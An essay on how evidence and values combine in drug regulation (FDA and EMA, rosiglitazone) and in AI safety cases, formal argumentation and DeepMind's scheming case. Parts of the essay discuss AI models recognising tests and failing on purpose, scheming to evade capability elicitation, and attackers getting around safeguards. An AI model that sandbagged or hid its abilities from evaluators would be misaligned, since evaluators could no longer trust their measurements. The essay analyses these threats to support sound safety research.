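
The two ratings are not fully independent, however. Suppose the true number of strokes prevented could be anywhere from 4 to 20. Panel A considers the drug worthwhile if it prevents at least 4 strokes, so the whole range supports its recommendation. Panel B needs more than 10 before it considers the costs, so the estimate is too imprecise for its purposes. In 2017 the GRADE group clarified that a certainty rating expresses confidence that an effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. If the panel chooses that threshold by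 weighing benefits against harms, its values affect the evidence rating, much as Rudner would have predicted. Reviewers can avoid this by publishing the range itself, as Betz recommended for ambiguous results, and letting each panel apply its own threshold.

### Two regulators and largely the same files

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) often judge the same drug at about the same time, so comparing their decisions tests how far shared evidence leads to shared decisions. In a paper printed in 2020, Kashoki and colleagues, then officials at the two agencies, compared decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies agreed more than 90% of the time, as Brennan (2019) reports in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*.

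In the first round, the FDA turned down eight drugs that the EMA approved, and the EMA turned down one that the FDA approved. Both agencies eventually approved all nine. After resubmissions and re-examinations, their final decisions differed on two other drugs, corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, which only the EMA approved.

Some of the early disagreement arose because the regulators had received different data. Companies often applied to the EMA later, with results from additional trials or longer follow-up. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it had usually just received data that the EMA had seen in its first review. *FDA first to global follow-on*, a study of expedited cancer approvals, found similar differences. Of 28 EMA approvals that followed the FDA's, 19 relied on the same main trial but differed in at least one part of the analysis. Regulators that cite the same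 trial may therefore be looking at different versions of its results.

In other cases, the agencies interpret the same trial differently. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because patients who took it had fewer hospital visits for painful crises than patients on a placebo. The EMA's committee considered that the main study had not shown that the drug reduced crises or hospital visits. The agencies disagreed about whether the drug worked, so more safety data or a higher tolerance for risk would not have resolved the disagreement.

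The two agencies agree less often when they have less evidence. *Considering Global Development?* (Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues, 2022) examined 151 drugs whose developers had asked both agencies for extra support early in development. The agencies gave the same answer for 93, or 62%. The researchers worked at the two agencies and could read both sets of internal files, so they could look for the cause of each of the 58 disagreements.

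| Main reason for different outcomes | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Different interpretation of the same data | 34 |
| Different rules for the two programmes | 13 |
| Different data submitted | 7 |
| Different treatments already available in each region | 4 |

The 34 drugs in the first row are those for which Hanaizi and colleagues found no other explanation, so "interpretation" may be too narrow a word. Seven of them were cancer drugs. The FDA accepted all seven and the EMA refused all seven, apparently because the agencies disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, all seven would go the same way only about once in 64 times. That suggests that the EMA was applying a higher standard for cancer drugs, although seven drugs are few and the two programmes have somewhat different criteria. Of the other 27 drugs, the EMA refused 16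 and the FDA refused 11, a difference that could easily be chance. A form with separate entries for each agency's standard and its reading of the data would have shown which of the two they disagreed about.

How much uncertainty a trial without a comparison group leaves is a scientific question, and two agencies can disagree about it for scientific reasons. Deciding how much of that uncertainty to tolerate when patients have no other treatment depends on values. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* goes too far when it argues that accepting or rejecting the uncertainty left by weaker trials is not a scientific problem at all and depends purely on the subjective preferences of those involved.

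Two regulators may approve different drugs without disagreeing. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, counted 814 FDA approvals of drugs for rare diseases. By the end of 2023, the EMA had not authorised 271 of them, but it had refused only 9. Companies had apparently never submitted most of the rest, perhaps because they did not expect to earn enough in Europe.

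These comparisons could show why the agencies disagreed, not just how often, because both agencies explain their decisions publicly. According to the EMA, Kashoki and colleagues took most of their information from public assessment reports and reviews, which contain each agency's rationale.

### Rosiglitazone

On 23 September 2010, the two agencies announced different decisions about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. Europe suspended it, and the United States kept it on the market under tight restrictions. In 2007, an analysis of earlier trials had raised concern about heart attacks, and two further studies appeared in June 2010.

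The EMA concluded that the accumulated data supported an increased risk to the heart. According to its *European Medicines Agency recommends suspension of Avandia, Avandamet and Avaglim* (2010), doctors in Europe could already prescribe the drug only as a second-line treatment, and not to patients with heart failure. The agency had also restricted its use in patients with narrowed heart arteries. Its committee could not find any further measure that would reduce the risk, so it decided the benefits no longer outweighed the risks.

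Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, was less convinced by the same research. She called the evidence of risk "not robust or consistent" in a memorandum quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*. But she also saw several signals of concern and no reliable evidence against them. The FDA limited the drug to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other medicines, and set up a restricted-access programme to enforce this.

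So the agencies differed in at least two ways. They interpreted the evidence differently, and the FDA had a restriction available that the EMA either had not considered or did not think would help. Their public explanations don't show which difference mattered more.

Offices inside the FDA disagreed as much as the agencies did. Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010) reports that two of them had given Woodcock opposing recommendations and that she chose a compromise. The agency's outside advisers had voted that July, 21 to 3 with the others taking neither side, that there were grounds for concern about the drug's heart risk compared with pioglitazone, a closely related drug. Despite this near agreement among those who took a side, the advisers were divided on what to do: 12 chose withdrawal, 10 chose restrictions with stronger warnings, 7 chose stronger warnings alone and 3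 chose no change.

According to GSK, the FDA also ordered an independent group to re-examine the records of a large trial, RECORD, which compared rosiglitazone with standard diabetes drugs. Critics had disputed how the trial's staff classified deaths and heart attacks, much as pathologists had disputed the tumours in the dioxin study. At the same time, the FDA halted TIDE, a trial meant to measure the heart risks of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone. Stopping TIDE protected patients from a drug that might harm them, but it also meant that the next verdict would lack evidence that could have settled the question.

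The re-examination of RECORD found no higher risk of heart attack or death than with the standard drugs. In November 2013, the FDA (2013) announced that it was removing some of the restrictions. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes the agency describing its level of concern as "considerably reduced". The FDA later ended the remaining safety programme, as *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* records. The cardiologist Steven Nissen, who had published one of the two studies of June 2010, was not persuaded. In *Rosiglitazone* (2013), he called the affair "a case of regulatory hubris".

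The new results did not oblige the EMA to follow the FDA. The EMA had said in 2010 that it would lift the suspension only if the company produced convincing data identifying a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Showing that a drug is no worse for the heart than its rivals does not identify such a group. The FDA, however, had asked for evidence about harm. Because both agencies had made clear in 2010 what evidence they wanted, a reader could have predicted that one set of results could change the FDA's decision without meeting the EMA's condition.

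### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug stays the same while researchers study it. The Women's Health Study of aspirin began in 1991 and published its main results in 2005, when pharmacies still sold the same aspirin. AI models can change within months, as when Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, so even a one-year trial would usually produce results about a model that most customers had stopped using. Evidence about one version is indirect evidence about the next, in GRADE's sense, and someone has to judge how much of it carries over.

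Medical researchers can also count outcomes that nearly everyone accepts as important, such as deaths and strokes. They often rely on substitutes, but they can later check them against these outcomes. The FDA approved rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar, and the dispute about heart attacks arose because researchers could later count them. AI testers have many substitutes, including practice networks and virology questions, but hardly any record of real disasters to check them against. Registering the number of break-ins in 60 attempts as the main outcome would stop a laboratory from switching to a more flattering measure, but would not make the practice network more realistic.

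Companies also pay for trials in medicine, and this alone need not make the trials unreliable. In Kaplan and Irvin's later group, 23 of the 25 trials had some industry money or free drugs, and nearly all of those still reported no benefit. But a government institute had also funded those trials, and the researchers had publicly registered their outcomes. An AI laboratory usually designs the test, builds the environment, writes the scoring rule and decides how much effort to put into the test. It can also run the whole test privately in an afternoon and register it after seeing the result. A drug company would find it much harder to hide a trial with thousands of patients in dozens of hospitals. Registration would therefore be less useful in AI than it has been in medicine, unless an outside party could see the logs of earlier runs or kept the test secret from the laboratory until the day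 it was run.

Researchers hide who is receiving the placebo in a drug trial because patients and doctors may behave differently if they know. The drug itself works the same way whether or not it is in a trial, but an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, and no analysis plan can correct for that afterwards.

Drug trials and AI evaluations differ most on rare and very serious harms. A trial with 3,000 patients and no cases of a particular side effect can rule out, by the rule of three, a rate above about 1 in 1,000. Regulators accept the remaining uncertainty because they can keep monitoring the drug after approval. Harm from a drug usually appears one patient at a time, and a regulator who sees it can restrict the drug, order further review and revise the decision, as the FDA did over three years with rosiglitazone. If an AI model might cause a single event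 that kills thousands of people, there may be no early cases to notice, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo the harm. Whoever approves such a model therefore has to rely much more on the evidence available before release, when the evidence is weakest.

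## How safety cases combine evidence and acceptance

Engineers who build nuclear power stations cannot wait for accidents to show whether a design is safe, so they argue for its safety in advance. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case concludes that a system is safe enough, so it includes a judgement about acceptable risk, whereas a drug company can finish its study report before anyone decides whether to approve the drug. A reviewer who tolerates less risk than the author can still use most of the safety case if she can find where it relies on the author's judgement about acceptable risk.

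### The parts of a safety case

Suppose the laboratory with the 60 failed break-ins writes a safety case for releasing its model. The simplest kind is an inability case, which argues that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards, because it lacks the skill.

```
SCOPE         the released version of Model X, available only
              through the laboratory's own service, for one year
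TOP CLAIM     as far as break-ins go, Model X is SAFE ENOUGH to
              release        <-- the acceptance threshold enters here
  ARGUMENT    the harm requires a skill that the model lacks
  CLAIM 1     Model X could cause a billion-dollar break-in only if
              it could reliably break into company networks alone
  CLAIM       Model X cannot do that
    ARGUMENT  a practice network can stand in for a real one
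    CLAIM 2   Model X cannot reliably get into the practice network
              and copy the file
      EVIDENCE  0 of 60 attempts succeeded (break-in-test-01)
    CLAIM 3   the practice network is no harder than a real one
    CLAIM 4   the testers drew out the model's best performance
    CLAIM 5   the model was trying
```

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. An argument explains why lower-level claims support a higher-level one, and evidence supports a claim directly. The scope gives the conditions under which the case holds. In the British defence standard that AISI quotes, a safety case shows that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". If the laboratory let people download Model X, it could not withdraw the copies later, so it would need a different safety case.

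Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a larger inability case for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with the ways an attacker might use a model and pick the easiest, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one of these, the model lets a technical non-expert find and exploit security flaws as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. They then choose tasks to stand in for the real attack, and explain how to test the model on them and why the results would be enough evidence.

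Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, using one of two notations. Goemans and colleagues use Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which they consider easier for newcomers. The other, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), has more kinds of element. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

| In the break-in case | CAE | GSN |
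|---|---|---|
| "Model X cannot do that" | Claim | Goal |
| "A practice network can stand in for a real one" | Argument | Strategy |
| The record of the 60 attempts | Evidence | Solution |
| "The model was trying" | Side-claim | Assumption |
| The released version, for one year | No separate element | Context |

In both notations, the evidence is a pointer to data or observations and contains no claim. The laboratory can therefore keep the data and observations in a separate file, and a reviewer who rejects the whole argument can still use them.

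### Where "safe enough" comes in

Nothing below the top claim mentions how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave that question out of their template. They treat it as a question of values that someone else must answer, after considering the benefits of the model. The laboratory can make the gap visible by rewriting the top claim with a variable:

*The probability that releasing Model X leads to a break-in costing over $1 billion within a year is less than t.*

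Each reviewer replaces t with her own acceptance threshold. Reviewers 1 and 2 from the earlier example both put the danger at 0.55%, so the claim is true at Reviewer 1's threshold of 1% and false at Reviewer 2's threshold of 0.1%. Both can still accept everything beneath it. Reviewer 4 doubts claim 5 because she thinks a dangerous model might fail on purpose, but she can still agree with the others on the scope, the evidence and the list of claims that would have to be true. Reviewer 3 accepts the test but started with a higher estimate of the danger. The case has no line for that starting estimate, so the laboratory should add one.

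The lower parts of the case still contain some judgements about acceptable risk. Someone chose $1 billion as the size of the harm, and a customer who would be ruined by a $10 million break-in needs a different case. Claim 2 also uses the vague word "reliably". Sixty failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 5%, which one reader might consider negligible and another alarming. The laboratory can avoid this by writing "on more than 5% of attempts" instead.

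The threshold for break-ins also depends on what other risks the model poses. Goemans and colleagues imagine separate cases for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and note that several acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable one. Ten independent risks of 1% each would give a 9.6% chance of at least one harm. A reviewer who will accept 1% in total has to divide that 1% among the cases.

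Goemans and colleagues expressed "unacceptable risk" in words because a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence allows. This is a good objection to a precise estimate of the risk, but it doesn't apply to the threshold t, which a reviewer chooses rather than measures. If the laboratory gave its estimate as a range, a reviewer whose threshold fell inside it would know that the evidence could not show whether the risk was above or below her threshold.

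Some industries use a rule instead of a single number for t. British nuclear regulators refuse to accept risks above one level and broadly accept risks below a much lower one. Between these levels, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", but may stop when a further improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth. Two reviewers could agree on the size of a risk in this range and still disagree about whether the laboratory should pay for another safeguard. Buhl and colleagues also mention comparative standards, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver.

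### Looking for reasons to doubt

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter way to build safety cases. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), the person writing the case builds the argument for safety, then searches for reasons to doubt it, and finally judges whether the remaining doubts are tolerable.

While building the argument, the author tries to make each step deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The 60 failures don't guarantee anything about real companies unless claims 3, 4 and 5 also hold. Writing these down as side-claims gives critics specific claims to challenge. If the author can't yet say what would complete a step, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a "something missing here" claim as a reminder.

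They also separate facts from inferences, much as a record separates findings from interpretations. In one of their examples, an analyst goes straight from a test report to a claim that a system is reliable. They split this into a fact, "Passed N tests", and an argument from that fact to reliability. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so they change the fact to N successes in a row with no other failures. An AI laboratory would need the same correction if it ran 600 attempts and reported only 60 with favorable results.

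A specific reason to doubt part of a case is a defeater. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For claim 3, it might be a real company whose network is easier to enter than the practice network.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence itself, for example by showing that the model's commands never reached the practice network.
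- An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. In 22 of the 60 attempts, Model X mentioned that it might be in a test, so it may have failed on purpose.

If critics sustain a doubt about claim 5, that claim and every claim that depends on it, including the top claim, lose their support. Lowering the acceptance threshold did not change the evidence, but a successful defeater removes support from the case for every reviewer who accepts the defeater. Formal argumentation has rules for computing which claims remain supported after such attacks.

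Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater, while the team that wrote the original case has to answer every defeater.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will remain, but they want a safety case's author to have looked for every credible doubt and made a conscious decision about each one that is left. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that in established industries a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

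This means the acceptance threshold also affects the case at the bottom of the tree. If the laboratory repeats the break-in test on a more realistic network and the model mentions a possible test in only 3 of 60 attempts, the laboratory may call the remaining doubt minor, and Reviewer 2 may disagree. An author also applies a threshold when deciding that evidence is strong enough to treat a claim as true, which is the decision that Rudner said involves values. The author should therefore list each remaining doubt, who accepted it and why, as well as putting t in the top claim.

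Counting resolved doubts is a poor substitute for listing the ones that remain. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that gives the number of resolved defeaters, or doubts, out of the total. A reader can tell from a score of nine out of ten that one doubt remains, but not whether it is trivial or fatal.

### How confidence carries upward

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case with confidence in a weather forecast. A forecaster who predicts sun may know that 95% of her predictions come true. The 95% measures her accuracy, and it could apply equally to a prediction of rain. Similarly, confidence in a safety case is the probability that its argument holds, not the probability of harm.

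To calculate it, a reviewer can give each claim at the bottom of the tree a probability and multiply them. If she is 95% sure of each of the five numbered claims in the break-in case, and the claims are independent, her confidence in all five is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

She is only 77% sure that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm, even though she was nearly certain of each part.

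The 23% is her probability that at least one of the claims is false, not her probability of a disaster. A false claim makes the harm possible but not inevitable. If she thinks the chance of a billion-dollar break-in would then be 2%, the overall risk is 0.23 × 2%, or just under 0.5%, which is low enough for Reviewer 1 but too high for Reviewer 2.

Another method is to add the doubts. Five doubts of 5% come to 25%, so confidence in all five claims is at least 75%. Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small, seven-component part of a cyberattack case. To be 95% confident in that part alone, a reviewer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. With the lower probabilities they picked for illustration, multiplying gave 20% and adding the doubts gave zero.

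The claims in a real case are unlikely to be independent. Barrett and colleagues note that several may depend on the same staff, budget and research. A rushed laboratory might build an unrealistic practice network and put too little effort into elicitation. If the five claims were either all true or all false, confidence in the whole case would be 95%. Without knowing how the claims are related, a reviewer can only place it between 75% and 95%. Shared causes raise the figure here because every claim has to be true, whereas in the earlier example they weakened the evidence from two sets of tests.

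Multiplying the probabilities also penalises a laboratory for disclosing more of its assumptions. A laboratory that lists ten assumptions, each 95% likely, gets an overall probability of about 60%. If it lists only five of them, it gets about 77% for the same model and the same tests.

The probabilities for the individual claims are also hard to obtain. To make them reproducible, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small OpenAI model to estimate, over several rounds, the chance that each of eight defeaters would be sustained. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the possibility that models scheme and evade attempts to draw out their abilities, was 19%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model share the same systematic errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right.

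Many specialists distrust numerical measures of confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby report that two researchers made small changes to the published examples for 12 such methods and found that every method could produce implausible results. Their later paper, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), argues that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby would use the calculated totals only to compare versions of an argument or to find where more work would help most.

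The five separate probabilities are more useful than their product when reviewers disagree. If one reviewer gives claim 5 a probability of 95% and another gives it 50%, they know to investigate claim 5. The products, 77% and 41%, would show only that they disagree.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

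*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outside reviewers assessed the case using Assurance 2.0, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument so openly, but they could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research. Its gaps were gaps in the reasons for deployment if DeepMind relied on it, but many could be left for later work if it was research. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, so their criticisms are good evidence of what it would need before anyone relied on it, but they don't show that DeepMind made a bad decision.

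DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, and had written in another paper that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers therefore had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

That choice affects one of their objections. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers replied with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike accident is a strong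 counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion limit.

DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but still expected its conclusion to hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether DeepMind thought the risks were tiny or worth taking.

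### Writing the decision down separately

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, proposed in August that companies describe four things separately. For the break-in case, they might look like this:

| Description | What the laboratory would write |
|---|---|
| Safety justification | The claims, arguments and evidence |
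| System in context | The released version, its tools, its users and the safeguards around it |
| Decision | Release to the public for a year, and what would follow if that were a mistake |
| Choice of decision | Why the laboratory is considering a public release and not a trial with a few vetted customers |

The decision-maker then writes her own statement. She says which parts of the case she understands, which she takes on trust and why, and which she does not understand. For each gap, she says whether her decision depends on it. She also gives her judgement of the case and her reasons.

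The team tried this on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp couldn't rely on DeepMind's scheming case, partly because that case covered only severe harm, which the outside reviewers defined as losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep its losses below $10 million, so even if DeepMind's conclusion were correct, RobotCorp could still lose nearly a hundred times its limit.

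When the team in the trial could not build a convincing case for deploying the agent, it asked instead whether RobotCorp should pay for better controls and more evidence. A company that considered only whether to deploy might have missed this option.

The trial shows that people can fill in the four descriptions, but not that doing so improves decisions. The company was fictional, the same small team played the expert and the decision-maker, and nobody ran the comprehension tests the team had designed. The separation is also incomplete, because the safety justification still has to show that the system is safe to deploy. If its top claim used a variable t for the threshold, the decision-maker's statement would set the value, and readers could see who chose it.

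### Safety cases or risk reports

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recommends that companies put less effort into safety cases and instead write risk reports. These would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and places where the evidence can't rule out a risk. Someone would have to judge which evidence matters, but the report would not need to state a level of risk. Greenblatt thinks shared evidence would help people more than one company's argument, because they disagree so much about the dangers of powerful AI.

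Greenblatt also worries that researchers who write safety cases may stop looking for signs that a model is unsafe, because their task is to argue that it's safe. He expects the pressure to be worse at an AI company, because the company would probably go ahead even without a good case, and would want the case to make the company look good.

Safety engineers have long worried about confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a well-known critic of safety cases, advises reviewers to try to show that a system is unsafe, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case followed her advice. Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that the same bias could lead AI developers to choose test tasks that are less likely to reveal a dangerous skill.

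The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review concluded that the aircraft's recent safety case should have caught the design flaws behind the fire. Those responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. One accident can't show how often safety cases fail in this way, and Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence about whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

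Outside critics can correct some of the bias. Barrett and colleagues describe a review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental missile launch. A participant credited the reviewers' different attitude, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the verdict can be fair even though the lawyers on each side are biased in opposite directions. The comparison works less well when one side holds most of the evidence. For example, the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had only what the company had published and a few clarifications.

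*Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that Greenblatt is describing bad safety cases, which safety engineers call "paper safety". A good one, it argues, gathers evidence about risks throughout a system's development. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made while designing it, and test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence. The break-in case is weak by this standard because its evidence begins after the laboratory has built the model. The reply gives companies a better standard, but Greenblatt's concern about incentives remains, since a company under pressure could also write a flattering account of its design process.

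Defenders of safety cases have a stronger objection, which Greenblatt sets out himself. They argue that developers should have to show their systems are safe, and should not go ahead if they can't. When evidence is sparse, people who demand a safety case will conclude that the company has failed to show its model is safe, while readers of a risk report might conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger.

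Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs on developers, and he wants them to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. But he expects that companies would respond to a demand for safety cases by writing bad ones, and that pointing out a poor safety case would not persuade anyone to take strong action, though compelling evidence of danger might. Neither side has much evidence about how companies, politicians and the public will behave.

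The burden of proof is a rule for deciding what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, and it does not have to depend on the type of document. If the evidence puts the risk somewhere between 0.1% and 3%, and a regulator's threshold is 1%, the regulator should refuse the release if the burden is on the developer and allow it if the burden is on the critics. Either a risk report or a safety case could supply that range. To get approval, the developer would still have to argue that the risk is below 1%. Greenblatt would let the developer include that argument in the risk report, as a safety case for outsiders to criticise.

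## How formal argumentation represents reviewers with different priorities

When outsiders criticise a safety case and the laboratory answers them, readers can lose track of which claims still stand. Researchers in formal argumentation, a field that spans logic and AI, have developed rules for working this out. Some of their models also allow for readers with different priorities, so two reviewers can apply the rules to the same arguments and find where they disagree.

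### Arguments and attacks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The content of the arguments plays no part in the theory. Suppose the laboratory is deciding whether to release Model X, and people have made four arguments:

- **A:** Release the model, because customers would benefit.
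- **B:** Hold it back, because it may help attackers.
- **C:** The model failed the proxy tests.
- **D:** The testers' elicitation was weak.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C:

```
D  -->  C  -->  B  -->  A
```

Nothing attacks D, so a reader should accept it and reject C. That leaves no accepted argument against B, so she should accept B and reject A.

Dung's definitions extend this reasoning to any graph. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another, and it defends an argument if its members attack every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. The set {B, D} is admissible because D attacks B's only attacker. The set {A, C} is conflict-free but not admissible, because neither A nor C attacks D.

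A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. The *grounded extension* contains the arguments that nothing attacks, the arguments those defend, and so on until there is nothing left to add. *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2017) explains that the two are the same if no chain of attacks loops back on itself. For Model X, both are {B, D}.

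A preferred extension is a position that someone could consistently defend, while the grounded extension contains only the arguments a sceptic would accept. The two can differ when two arguments attack each other. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. There are two preferred extensions, one for each view of Nixon, but the grounded extension is empty.

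### Ranking the values

In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon (2003) argued that Dung's theory suited disputes about facts better than disputes about what to do. Two people can agree that higher taxes would promote equality, that lower taxes would promote enterprise, and that equality and enterprise are both good, and still vote differently. Bench-Capon therefore labelled each argument with the value it promotes and called each possible ranking of the values an *audience*.

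An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. A successful attack is called a defeat. To find out which arguments an audience accepts, a reader deletes the attacks that fail for that audience and applies Dung's rules to the rest.

In the release example, A promotes benefit and B promotes caution. C and D are claims of fact, and Bench-Capon requires every audience to rank fact above all other values, because ranking it lower would be wishful thinking. D therefore defeats C, and B stands, for every reviewer. If a reviewer ranks caution above benefit, B defeats A and the reviewer refuses the release, but if the reviewer ranks benefit higher, B's attack fails and A survives.

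This second reviewer accepts both A and B without contradicting herself. She agrees that the model may help attackers and that this is a reason to hold it back, but she thinks the benefits matter more. If the laboratory wanted each audience to reach a single decision, it could add an attack from A to B, and she would then accept A and reject B.

Now the laboratory runs a new test with much better elicitation, and the model fails again. Call this argument E. It attacks D:

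```
E  -->  D  -->  C  -->  B  -->  A
```

E defeats D, so C returns. C then defeats B, and both audiences accept A.

| Arguments made | Accepted if benefit ranks first | Accepted if caution ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | A, B, D | B, D |
| E added, attacking D | A, C, E | A, C, E |
| D and E attack each other | A, B, D or A, C, E | B, D or A, C, E |

Before the new test, the reviewers disagreed only about A, because they disagreed about whether B's attack on it succeeded. No test could have shown which value they should rank higher. The new test still ended their disagreement, because it removed B, so their verdicts on A no longer depended on how they ranked the values. Evidence can therefore settle a dispute about a decision even when the people involved still hold different values.

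In the last row of the table, a critic replies that the elicitation in the new test was weak too. D and E then attack each other, like the two arguments about Nixon, and each audience has two preferred extensions. The reviewer who puts benefit first accepts A in both, so she doesn't need to know which side is right about elicitation, but the reviewer who puts caution first accepts A only if E prevails, so she has a reason to ask for a third test. Barrett and colleagues want safety teams to prioritise which doubts they investigate, because time and staff are short. A team could use a graph like this to see which doubts could change somebody's decision.

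### Acceptance by every audience

Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, *subjectively acceptable* if only some do, and *indefensible* if none does. Before the new test, B and D were objectively acceptable, A was subjectively acceptable, and C was indefensible. Afterwards, A, C and E were objectively acceptable, and B and D were indefensible. "Objectively" means only that the ranking of values doesn't affect whether the argument is accepted. A would still be objectively acceptable in the graph even if the laboratory had misreported the new test.

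Audiences can also accept the same argument for different reasons. Bench-Capon uses an example from legal philosophy in which Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters Carla's house and uses some of hers. The first argument is that he may do this to save his life. The second is the objection that he is violating her property rights, and the third is the reply that he is not violating them if he compensates her. Someone who ranks life above property accepts the first argument because the objection fails, while someone who ranks property above life accepts it because compensation answers the objection. If Hal could not pay, only the first person would still think he was justified.

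A laboratory could have the same kind of fragile agreement. Suppose two reviewers approve a release, one because she puts benefit first and the other because software blocks dangerous requests. If attackers found a way around the software, only the first would still approve. A graph with both reviewers' rankings would show the laboratory this risk in advance.

Checking every audience takes more work as the number of values grows, because two values have 2 possible rankings and five have 120. Bench-Capon expected most disputes to involve only a few values, and showed that a reader can usually determine an argument's status without checking every ranking.

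### Standards of proof

Reviewers who rank the values in the same way may still demand different amounts of proof. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, developed a model for legal disputes in which each statement has arguments for and against it, and a standard that those arguments have to meet. An argument is defensible if its premises hold. The three standards, from weakest to strongest, are:

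- **Scintilla of evidence:** there is at least one defensible argument for the statement.
- **Best argument:** some defensible argument for the statement is stronger than every defensible argument against it.
- **Dialectical validity:** there is at least one defensible argument for the statement and none against it.

The model does not determine which arguments are stronger. In a trial, that is the jury's job.

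In one example, a defendant in a murder trial pleads self-defence. One witness says the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and another says the defendant had time to run away. If neither testimony is stronger, the plea succeeds in a criminal court, where the prosecution has to disprove it, but fails in a civil court, where the defendant has to prove it. The two courts can reach different conclusions from the same testimony without either having misjudged a witness.

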